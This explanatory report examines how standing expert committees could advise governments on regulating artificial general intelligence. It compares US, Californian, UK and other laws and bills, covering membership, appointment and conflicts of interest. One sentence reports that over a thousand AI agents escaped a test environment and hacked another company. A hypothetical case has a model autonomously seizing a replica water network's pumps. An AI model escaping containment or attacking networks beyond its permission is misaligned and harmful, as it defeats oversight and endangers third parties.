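# Standing expert committees for regulating artificial general intelligence: design, mandate and reporting

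## What a standing expert committee on AGI is

A standing expert committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a permanent body of scientists, officials and outside experts. It follows the progress of AI, advises a government on the conditions under which companies may build or release advanced systems, and recommends changes to the law. It does not license or fine anyone. Governments have long used such committees in fields like nuclear safety, medicines and gene technology, where decision-makers seldom know enough science to decide alone. The idea is new for AGI, and only a handful of laws and bills provide for such a committee.

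A working definition of AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most kinds of cognitive work. Experts dispute the definition, and some set the bar higher. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), for example, describes AI that equals or surpasses people in all cognitive areas. "Most" is more useful for a committee, because if its duties began only when AI could do everything, it might sit idle while machines took over most office work and scientific research. In any case, the committee's work starts well before AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reported broad agreement among experts and officials that the dangers build up gradually, as systems reason better and act more independently, rather than appearing at a single milestone.

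Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An authorisation is official permission that a developer needs before it trains, releases or uses a system. An authorisation condition is a requirement attached to that permission, such as a test to pass or a limit on who may use the model. Frontier developers have mostly worked without authorisations, which drug companies have needed for generations. The campaign group ControlAI wants the UK to license developers whose models exceed set levels of computing power and general ability. The US government has chosen a voluntary approach and finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported the next month that the White House had not released the text.

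Statutes are slow to pass, so legislatures often let a minister or an agency fill in the details through rules called delegated legislation. Suppose an Act requires safety tests for every model above a capability threshold (a level of measured ability at which a legal duty begins) and lets the minister set the threshold. The minister can then change the threshold by signing new regulations, but the government would need another Act to abolish the tests or extend them to a kind of system that the first Act does not mention.

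### Standing committees and their neighbours

A standing committee keeps a fixed mandate, the tasks and powers that a law or order gives it, from year to year. Its members serve set terms, and a secretariat keeps its files. Britain has many such bodies, and the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) gives guidance on running them. The code does not formally cover SAGE, which advises British ministers in emergencies. SAGE has no members, only participants whom the government calls on according to the crisis and who change from meeting to meeting.

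Permanence also lets a committee choose its own questions. The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, designed their Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Emerging Impacts to track technical advances and choose its own topics for closer study. A commission set up to answer one question can't do this, which is a handicap in AI because ministers may not have thought to ask the important question.

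The committee advises the regulator, which is the public authority that grants or refuses authorisations and enforces the law. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work similarly at the international level, with one body building expert consensus and another setting standards and perhaps monitoring compliance.

A government testing institute produces evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before their release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it has no legal power to make them share a model. That may change. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that ministers had proposed a clause in a cybersecurity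 bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works by agreement. In June 2026 it announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its parent agency, NIST, describes it on the centre's web page as industry's main point of contact for testing.

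Proposals differ on whether a testing institute should also regulate. ControlAI would make AISI the licensing authority, while the Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, wants it to be independent, technical and without regulatory powers. A committee would have a separate job under either plan, because the testing institute runs experiments, while the committee weighs the results against other evidence and recommends what to do.

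A task force is set up to do one job for a short time, though some grow into longer-lasting bodies. Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce began work in April 2023, and by November the government had turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

Many parliaments also call their permanent committees "standing committees", but these consist of politicians and hold powers that expert advisers usually lack. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), has up to six members from each House and can demand documents and question witnesses. Its members scrutinise the government, and experts give evidence to them.

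A frontier developer may also have its own safety board. The board can know a model better than any outsider does, and if it has enough authority inside the company, it can stop a release faster than any regulator. But it sees only that company's systems, answers to the company, and can keep its concerns private unless the law requires disclosure.

### Three tasks

The committee monitors what the newest systems can do, in every country that builds them, and how quickly that is changing. Much of the data it needs already exists. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* factsheet (2025), AISI's first public survey of trends drew on two years of tests covering cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people.

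The committee advises on authorisation conditions, which are the terms on which the regulator should allow a system, or a class of systems, to go ahead under current law. It also recommends changes to the law when existing rules cover the wrong systems or fail to address a danger.

The committee's tasks depend on one another. A committee that only advised on applications would miss systems that fall outside the legal definition, because developers would not have to submit them. If it only monitored systems, there would be no set point at which anyone had to act on its reports.

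### One finding, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks the regulator for permission to release a new model to the public. The government's testing institute has tested the model 40 times on a replica of a water company's computer network. In 6 of those runs, the model broke in and took control of the pumps without human help. The developer's previous model failed all 40 times. The institute and the developer each send their own results to the committee's secretariat.

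One member does paid consulting for the developer, so she declares the interest and leaves the discussion, as expected under the British code. The rest begin by asking whether the finding is real. Six successes in 40 runs is 15%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. If the two models were equally able, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in forty. The members accept that something has changed. They find it harder to settle what the result means outside the laboratory, because the replica had no human defenders, so they ask the institute to repeat the test with a security team on duty. In 100 further runs, the model succeeds 4 times.

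An attacker with a cheap AI system can try 50 similar networks. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. The committee therefore advises the regulator to permit the release only if the developer checks the identity of any customer who wants the model's hacking-related functions and reports serious misuse within three days. One member would refuse permission outright, and the chair records this dissent in the minutes and in the advice.

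The committee also notices that the developer trained this model with surprisingly little computing power, barely more than the threshold at which the Act requires developers to seek permission. A rival could soon match the model while staying below that threshold. The committee therefore separately recommends that the minister lower the threshold by regulations now, and later amend the Act so that the duty to seek permission depends on measured ability instead of computing power.

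The regulator and the minister then decide what to do with the committee's advice. The regulator adopts the identity checks but allows ten days for reports, because the developer has shown that it cannot investigate an incident in three. The minister lowers the threshold but declines, for now, to promise a new Act. Under the principles annexed to the UK government's code, advisers should respect the government's democratic mandate to weigh factors other than science. In return, a minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet the chair first, and the government should explain its reasons publicly, especially when it departs from the advice. The code is guidance, so these expectations are not legally binding.

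The committee publishes its advice and the regulator publishes its decision, both without the details that would help an attacker. Six months later, the members review the case again. The developer has reported nine serious attempts at misuse, two of them through stolen accounts that passed the identity check. The committee advises a stricter check. It now also has to consider a rival's model that does the same thing at a third of the price.

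In Britain in late 2026, this chain would break in two places. The institute would see the model only if the developer agreed, and no authority could attach conditions to the release or forbid it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed both among the gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

### The case for a committee

The main argument for a standing committee is speed. A parliament may pass one major statute on a technology in a decade, while frontier developers release new models several times a year, so any technical threshold in an Act is likely to become outdated. The same MPs concluded that regulation will have to become more flexible. Delegated legislation makes this possible, but someone still has to tell the minister when a rule is out of date and what should replace it. A committee that follows the field continuously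 can do that sooner than a panel the government assembles after each surprise.

Governments also lack expertise. The panellists at a Federation of American Scientists event in the US Capitol in September 2025 judged that the federal government lacked the capacity to respond well to more general and autonomous AI, and that its efforts were fragmented and aimed at today's applications. Hiring helps, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people to government for less than private employers pay. But few states could hire on AISI's scale, and a committee can get a few days' work a month from specialists who would never join the civil service.

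The remaining argument is that advice should outlast the minister or president who first asked for it. The American testing centre shows what happens otherwise. ABC News reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Officials there now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will alter or mute their findings, while others expect the connection to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Committee members with fixed terms and a legal duty to publish would be harder to silence, though how much harder depends on who can dismiss them.

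### The case against

Opponents reply that a committee takes too long. The extra runs in the invented case might take two months, and the developer could be training a successor model by then. A law can limit the delay by setting a deadline for the regulator to decide, with or without the committee's advice.

It is much harder to stop a government from using advice as a reason to wait. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, described how British ministers answered a parliamentary committee that had called for a modest AI law. Ministers said they would legislate if existing measures proved inadequate, they had found a well-targeted remedy, they had lost confidence in voluntary commitments, and current legal powers were insufficient. That was in 2024 or earlier, and in November 2026 the country still had no legislative framework for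 frontier AI. The advisers were politicians, and a scientific committee would give ministers a better excuse to wait, since some of the science is unsettled on most questions about AI. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that an expert commission would have limited research to draw on and would have to resist attempts to politicise its work. Government testing has since eased the shortage of research, but the American centre's troubles suggest that politicisation is as serious a problem as they feared.

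Responsibility can also become unclear when one body measures, another advises, a third decides and a minister sets the thresholds, because each can blame another after an accident. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insisted that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". An advisory committee is formally compatible with that, but a minister facing an unpopular choice will be tempted to treat its advice as the decision.

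The most serious objection to a standing committee is that a government could easily appoint one instead of acting, since doing so is cheap and offends no developer. Expert advice could help fill one of the ten gaps that the MPs found in Britain, the missing definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The other nine, which include access to models, compulsory incident reports, a power to halt deployment and protection for whistleblowers, mainly require duties on companies or powers for officials. Supporters can answer only that a standing committee could at least name the missing powers in public each year.

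## AGI committees in laws and bills so far

The clearest example of an AGI committee in law is in the US Defense Department. Congress created it in section 1535 of the fiscal year 2026 defence act, enacted on 18 December 2025. The other American texts are bills, drafts and one vetoed bill, and they differ most in whom the experts would advise. The Pentagon's committee advises a department that buys and uses AI, while two bills would place a board beside a civilian regulator. Several newer proposals rely on outside testers, and a British bill would give the work to a minister.

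### The Pentagon's committee

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the section in full. The section required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Thirteen officials are members by virtue of their office. Two of them co-chair the committee: the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the country's second-ranking military officer, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other eleven are the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer.

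The Secretary may add people from elsewhere in the department and from "innovation centers". The latter category leaves limited room for outsiders, because the section defines an innovation ecosystem as a network that includes companies and universities. But the Secretary decides whether to appoint anyone from it, and no seat is reserved for an independent scientist.

The committee has six duties:

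- write a policy for how the department evaluates, adopts and governs AI more advanced than anything that exists today, up to and including AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from frontier models to brain-inspired computing
- assess how adversaries may use AI and whether they are pursuing AGI
- study how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders
- develop a strategy for adopting it, with limits that keep people in charge of decisions and ways for a human to override the system
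- analyse the threat from hostile uses of advanced AI and propose defences

This broad monitoring mandate covers foreign as well as American progress. It mostly omits the other two tasks of a standing committee. The members have no say over what a company may build or sell, and no duty to recommend changes to the law. Their policy concerns only the Pentagon's own conduct.

Section 1533 of the same act gives the nearest thing to an authorisation role to a different body, a team led by the chief AI officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the department's models and a process for approving their uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, note that the duty to assess covers only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year, and excludes systems still in research or testing. A very capable model that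 only fifty intelligence analysts use could therefore go unassessed, although it is the sort of system an AGI committee would worry about.

The steering committee must meet at least once every three months. By 31 January 2027 the Deputy Secretary must send the defence committees of Congress a report on the steering committee's findings and publish the unclassified part. The rest may go in a classified annex. Since the Deputy Secretary also co-chairs the steering committee, no outsider helps produce either the findings or the report. A sunset clause ends the arrangement on 31 December 2027. If the committee started on its deadline and met only as often as required, it would hold three or four meetings before the report and about seven in total.

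It is unclear whether the committee started by its deadline. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met. They don't treat this as cause for alarm, because the department has no duty to announce either step. Still, until the committee's report falls due, outsiders can't tell whether it is at work or doesn't exist. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the Defense Secretary for a staff briefing on the plans for the committee within 60 days. Congress could have made such briefings compulsory, as it did for the section 1533 team, which must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone.

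The section also provides no staff or budget. The members already have some of the busiest jobs in the American military, and Basumallik and colleagues expect them to be tempted to pass the work to subordinates, who might satisfy Congress with a report while putting off the harder disagreements. The same commentary also gives reasons for optimism. Pentagon programmes compete fiercely for money and attention, and a committee this senior, with a deadline, can force the department to think about a subject it would otherwise neglect. Earlier Pentagon committees helped spur work on software modernisation and autonomous systems.

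The timing of the report is a bigger handicap, because the committee can only ask the department to revise decisions it has already made. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell in early October, almost four months before the committee's report. Hegseth had already written in a January memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

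After January 2027 the committee has eleven months left and nothing it must produce. It could use that time to put its findings into practice, but only pressure from Congress would make it do so. Congress gave the section 1533 team, which assesses today's models, until the end of 2030, three years after the end date it set for the committee, whose job is to look ahead.

### From bill to act

Senator Mike Rounds had proposed the committee in July 2025 in a separate bill, *S. 2604* (2025). The bill named the same offices and set the same report date and sunset, but it used the title "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* described the version that came out of talks between the House and the Senate, which had the present name and wider duties.

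Most of the changes made the committee more cautious. Rounds's text asked for a strategy to adopt AGI, with "ethical and policy guardrails" and financing ideas such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. The act dropped the financing ideas and added technical guardrails, human override, the policy on systems beyond the current state of the art, and the quarterly meetings. It also widened most of the duties from AGI to advanced AI in general and left AGI undefined, so members don't have to settle whether a system counts as AGI before they may study it.

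The rewrite did not bring in outsiders or lengthen the committee's life. This may be partly because the provision was part of the annual defence act, where the easiest thing to do is to give the Pentagon an order. The act is one of the few bills that Congress has to pass each year, so it attracts proposals that might never pass alone.

### An office instead of a committee

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Representative Pat Harrigan proposed adding an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the next year's defence bill. The initiative would be under the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and one official and a staff would do the work rather than a committee.

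The chief AI officer's work is more concrete than the steering committee's. The officer would study the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, sort AGI into tiers by capability, and run war games about AGI crises. These would produce plans for working with AI companies and data-centre operators in an emergency, and a list of gaps in the department's legal powers. The officer would also assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a single secure project. A separate group of analysts would write classified assessments of China's and other adversaries' military AI at least once a year.

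Several clauses would fix weaknesses of section 1535:

- **Staff.** At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. An exchange programme would send staff to leading AI laboratories and companies for at least 90 days at a time.
- **Reports.** The Secretary would report to the armed services committees within 180 days, again within another 180 days, and yearly after that, with a briefing each time.
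- **Benchmarks.** The chief AI officer would set measurable targets for every duty, and the later reports would have to explain any that the office missed.
- **Legislation.** The officer would make policy recommendations to the Secretary, the president and Congress, including proposals for new laws.

The amendment also sets no end date. Of the American texts compared here, it comes closest to creating a permanent source of advice on AGI legislation, though only on matters of national security.

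Its weakness is a lack of independence. The officer works for the Secretary, who would send the main reports. The officer also has no fellow members who could record a dissent. The exchange programme would keep staff up to date by placing them in companies that may want to sell to the Pentagon. The first report would have to identify the office's past deficiencies in organisation, staff qualifications and coordination, which shows some doubt about the office.

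The House accepted the amendment in July 2026, with little sign that members had debated AGI. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a running list of the amendments and their results, shows it as number 153, in a package of 54 that the House adopted by voice vote. The rules allowed 40 minutes of debate for the whole package, which also included a study of copper use and coverage of cranial helmets for babies. The House Rules Committee had circulated a one-sentence summary of the amendment that mentioned tracking Chinese AI and preparing to counter hostile AI, but not AGI.

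The vote did not make the initiative law. The House passed the full defence bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. The House released its own version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. To become law, Harrigan's initiative must be in the version that both chambers finally pass.

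If it got one on the House's terms by the end of December 2026, its first full report could come as late as the end of December 2027. The steering committee would expire that same week, so the Pentagon would move from one AGI body to the other with very little overlap in their reports to Congress.

### Boards beside a civilian regulator

California came close to creating a stronger body in 2024. SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to state senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The legislature's leaders would have chosen the other four, including two academics.

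The board proposed in SB 1047 would have had to approve a state agency's regulations before they could take effect. The agency was to update the rules each year, including the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law, so this threshold could have changed every year without a new act. But nine appointees would have had a veto over public rules, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that ministers or elected officials decide how much risk to accept. The board would have had no say over individual models, because the bill did not require developers to get permission before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

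A federal version of the idea returned in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill after more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a cabinet-level agency and an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of AI experts, which would give the agency independent scientific and technical advice. Advanced AI development would stop until the agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

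On paper, this is the American proposal closest to a standing committee that advises a regulator. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so its advisory board would regularly have real cases to consider. But the ban on superintelligence would limit the board's advice, because the summary defines superintelligence broadly enough to include much of what other texts call AGI. The board could help the agency recognise a forbidden system or set terms for weaker ones, but it could not propose conditions for releasing AGI.

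The summary leaves almost all of the board's design open. It does not specify the number of members or how they would be appointed or dismissed, and it neither gives the board access to company data nor requires it to publish. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the same day that the full text was not yet public. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, and the sponsors would then have to start again.

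### Testers in place of advisers

The newest American proposals give outside experts the different job of examining particular AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a model bill called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The bill would require independent safety testing before developers use or deploy certain systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The group's summary does not describe an advisory committee.

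California's lawmakers opened their new session that month with two bills on frontier AI. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. Evaluators assigned by the state would check the large developers, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would require developers to report monthly how they divide their computing power between research, customers and safety work. The emergency office could then cap the share for frontier research, set a minimum for safety, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research.

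As Newsweek describes them, neither bill includes a standing expert committee, though SB 27 might benefit from one. To choose a sensible cap, the emergency office would have to judge how fast AI research is accelerating, how much of that acceleration comes from computing power, and how a given limit would affect safety work that needs the same machines. An evaluator who checks one company's figures cannot answer those questions. SB 1047 would have put comparable decisions about thresholds before a board of specialists.

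The main bipartisan proposal in Congress also relies on private organisations to check developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would make developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations as its other main provisions on frontier models, but does not list an advisory committee. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which could undo parts of the Californian bills.

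The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a later text on Trahan's website, includes a definition that treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. Testers can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous task, but any committee applying this definition would need other kinds of knowledge and considerable political judgement to weigh that result against benefits such as medical research or cheaper software.

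### A minister without a committee

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would give the Home Secretary much of the work that a committee might do. ControlAI wrote the draft with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced the bill in Parliament. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that the bill lacks government support, and that private members' bills without it usually have little chance of becoming law. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government was looking at narrower measures on national security instead.

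ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, so it includes no licences for a committee to advise on. For less powerful systems, the Home Secretary would have to make regulations that stop developers from materially improving those systems' ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money, or develop dangerous technology such as weapons.

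Before making those regulations, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" that sets out the threats, explains how each precaution reduces them, and gives evidence that the precautions are strong enough and go no further than the threats require. The Home Secretary would have to review the assessment whenever the regulations changed materially, and at least every six months.

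The minister would also have to keep plans for an emergency, such as the discovery that someone abroad is building a superintelligent system, and test them in an exercise every six months. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee would see the full plans. A yearly report would cover international risks and progress towards a treaty.

This scheme refers to experts mainly to define a legal test. An improvement in one of the four skills is "material" if a person with relevant expertise in evaluating AI would regard it as a meaningful increase. No clause requires the Home Secretary to consult such a person. The Home Secretary must have regard to the best scientific evidence, but would also decide what that evidence is.

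The arrangement does have advantages over the Pentagon's, because one named politician is responsible for the result and a six-month interval is much better for AI than a single report in two years. The assessment's four questions would also suit a committee advising a regulator.

The Home Secretary would both write the precautions and judge whether they are adequate, and Parliament would have only a weak check on that judgement. The regulations would take effect unless either House voted them down. Only some larger steps, such as adding a fifth skill to the list, would need both Houses to vote in favour. A short amendment could require the Home Secretary to publish an expert committee's opinion beside each assessment, which would add outside judgement while leaving the decision with the minister.

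### The texts side by side

| Text | Members | Tasks | Role in authorisation | Reports | End date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535, US defence act for fiscal 2026 | 13 named defence officials, plus others the Secretary chooses | Forecasts, adversaries, Pentagon policy and strategy | None | One, by 31 January 2027, with a public part | 31 December 2027 | Law; no public sign of the committee by 30 June 2026 |
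| Rounds's S. 2604 (2025) | The same offices | Similar, but limited to AGI | None | The same | The same | Reappeared, with changes, in section 1535 |
| Harrigan amendment (2026) | No committee; the Pentagon's chief AI officer and staff | Monitoring, war games, response plans, proposals for new laws | None | Two in the first year, then yearly | None | Adopted by the House in July 2026; not law |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | AI experts; number and appointment open | Scientific and technical advice to a new agency | Could advise on the agency's model reviews | None in the summary | None in the summary | Announced in September 2026 |
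| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Nine appointees of the governor and legislature | Approval of the state's yearly rule changes | Approves general rules, not single models | No regular report; yearly rule changes | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, ControlAI's draft (2026) | No committee; the Home Secretary | Precautions, emergency plans, treaty talks | None; a ban without licences | Assessment reviewed at least every six months; yearly report | None | Introduced in September 2026 without government support |

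No law or model bill published by early December 2026 appears to give one committee of officials and outside experts all three tasks (monitoring, advice on authorisations and recommendations for new laws). The authorisation column is the emptiest because most of these texts don't require a developer to seek permission for each model, so a committee would have no applications to consider. The Sanders–Casar bill might change that through its model reviews, but the summary does not connect the board to them.

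Mixed membership is less of an obstacle, since American lawmakers have proposed it before. A bill from the 2023–24 Congress, published on GovInfo, would have created an AI task force of government representatives and six to ten outsiders from civil society, industry and universities. The president would have appointed the outsiders and chosen the chair. By contrast, the EU's scientific panel, which can send the regulator formal warnings about models, and the UN's panel on AI consist of independent experts and exclude officials.

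India and Brazil both propose separate but connected groups for officials and experts. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 propose a group of senior officials, advised by a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The guidelines are not law, so the committee has no statutory mandate. Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, would create a council of regulators and a separate committee of experts and scientists. Both plans cover AI in general without singling out AGI. Separating the groups lets scientists reach a view before officials start to bargain over it, but it also lets officials meet without the scientists.

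## Who sits on the committee and who can remove them

A minister who can appoint sympathetic members or remove awkward ones can avoid having to answer a committee's objections. Most of the AGI bills contain little about membership, so the best evidence comes from company ethics boards, drug regulation and two occasions when a government dismissed its scientific advisers.

### Size and mix

Some AI companies have set up boards to review the ethics of their own products. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) found in *How to design an AI ethics board* that most had 10 to 20 members. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, had 22, and Google's short-lived council had eight. Small groups agree more easily, but one member's conflict of interest matters more in them. Larger groups can handle more cases, and Schuett and colleagues suggest basing the size on the workload.

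Another reason not to make an AGI committee small is that it needs people who understand machine learning, testing, cybersecurity, biology, law and economics. If it has only one expert in each field, it could have to decide a case about biological weapons without a biologist because that member has withdrawn. Having two experts in each field would require twelve members.

Officials know what powers the government has and can read classified material, but their careers depend on the ministers who receive the advice. Every member of the Pentagon's committee is an official, so none of them is free of that pressure. Instead of sitting as members, officials could attend without a vote to brief the committee and answer questions.

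In 1945, when the US government was about to use the atomic bomb, the Interim Committee advised the president on nuclear energy. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the committee took advice from a panel of four physicists who were not full members. Many other scientists on the bomb project rejected the panel's view on using the bomb against Japan. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts to be full members of the board that would oversee a government AGI project, and the argument applies equally to an advisory committee.

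### Appointment, terms and resources

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the board follow the appointment rules of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate must confirm them. No party may hold more than three seats. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose.

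The list is the part most worth copying, particularly if the law requires a minister to choose from it or explain publicly why not. The party cap would be less useful for an AGI committee, because many scientists have no public party and the most important division on such a committee is between those who expect AGI to be catastrophic and those who don't.

Members could also choose their own successors. Schuett and colleagues think this makes a board more independent, though members might appoint people who agree with them. The first appointments matter most. Google chose the members of its own council in 2019, staff petitioned against two of them, and the company closed the council a week after announcing it.

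Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can renew twice. If a committee of twelve has staggered three-year terms, four seats come up each year, so a new minister who renewed nobody would appoint a majority only in the second year. But a member who hopes for renewal has a reason to please the minister. A single five-year term removes that incentive, though some members' first-hand knowledge of frontier models would be several years old by the end.

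Axon, which makes police equipment, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting, and the board held two official meetings a year. Members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time for a reported six-figure salary. An AGI committee that reviews several major models a year would need to pay closer to what Meta does, because a university scientist can't give up a day a week without pay. If the work is unpaid, those who can afford to do it will often have employers with an interest in the result.

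A minister can also weaken a committee by cutting its funding or reassigning its staff. The law should therefore give the committee its own budget and let the chair hire the secretariat, which would read test results between meetings and draft the committee's advice.

### Balance and openness under US law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that advise the US government and have at least one member who is not a federal employee. It does not cover a committee made up entirely of federal employees, such as the Pentagon's.

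The Act requires a membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the committee's work. The agency must also protect the advice from improper influence, whether by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. It has to file a charter, announce meetings in advance, normally open them to the public, keep detailed minutes and make the committee's papers available. The agency's head can close a meeting for reasons such as protecting classified information or trade secrets, but must give those reasons in writing. Most meetings of an AGI committee could easily end up closed, since the most important test results would often qualify for this exception.

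An agency officer must approve each meeting and its agenda, and can adjourn the meeting. The Act does not define "balanced", and American judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce the requirement. The Act also does not protect members from removal. Under its implementing regulations, whoever appointed them can remove them at will unless a statute or another founding document provides otherwise.

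### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, or have left and still own shares. A committee can exclude these people, require them to recuse themselves from particular cases, let them take part if they disclose their interests, or give them seats without votes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of experience with these choices, because committees of outside experts advise it on whether to approve drugs. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites a newspaper investigation which found that at least one voting member had a conflict of interest at 92% of meetings held between January 1998 and June 2000. At the 102 meetings about a specific product, a third of the experts had one. The FDA regularly issued waivers to let such members take part. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline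 development*, it granted them on the grounds that the interest was too small to affect the member's integrity and that the need for the member's services outweighed the conflict.

Pham-Kanter (2014) examined whether financial ties were associated with favourable votes on the FDA's drug committees. The data covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 voting members on 1,168 questions, at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter used a statistical model to compare the votes of members with different kinds of ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review.

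| Member's financial ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, relative to members without ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

If a member without ties had an even chance of supporting the sponsor, a member with an interest in the sponsor alone would have about a 60% chance (odds of 1.49), and a member on the sponsor's advisory board would have about an 83% chance. The result for members with ties to both sides can't be distinguished from no effect. These results don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, because companies may hire advisers who already think well of their products.

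A second study of FDA drug committees, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found less cause for concern. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval by the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts, but less likely by a broader measure. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than money did. The working-paper version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found that members' average expertise dropped sharply after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded people with conflicts. The loss of expertise from strict exclusion would probably be greater in AI, where fewer people have worked on the largest models.

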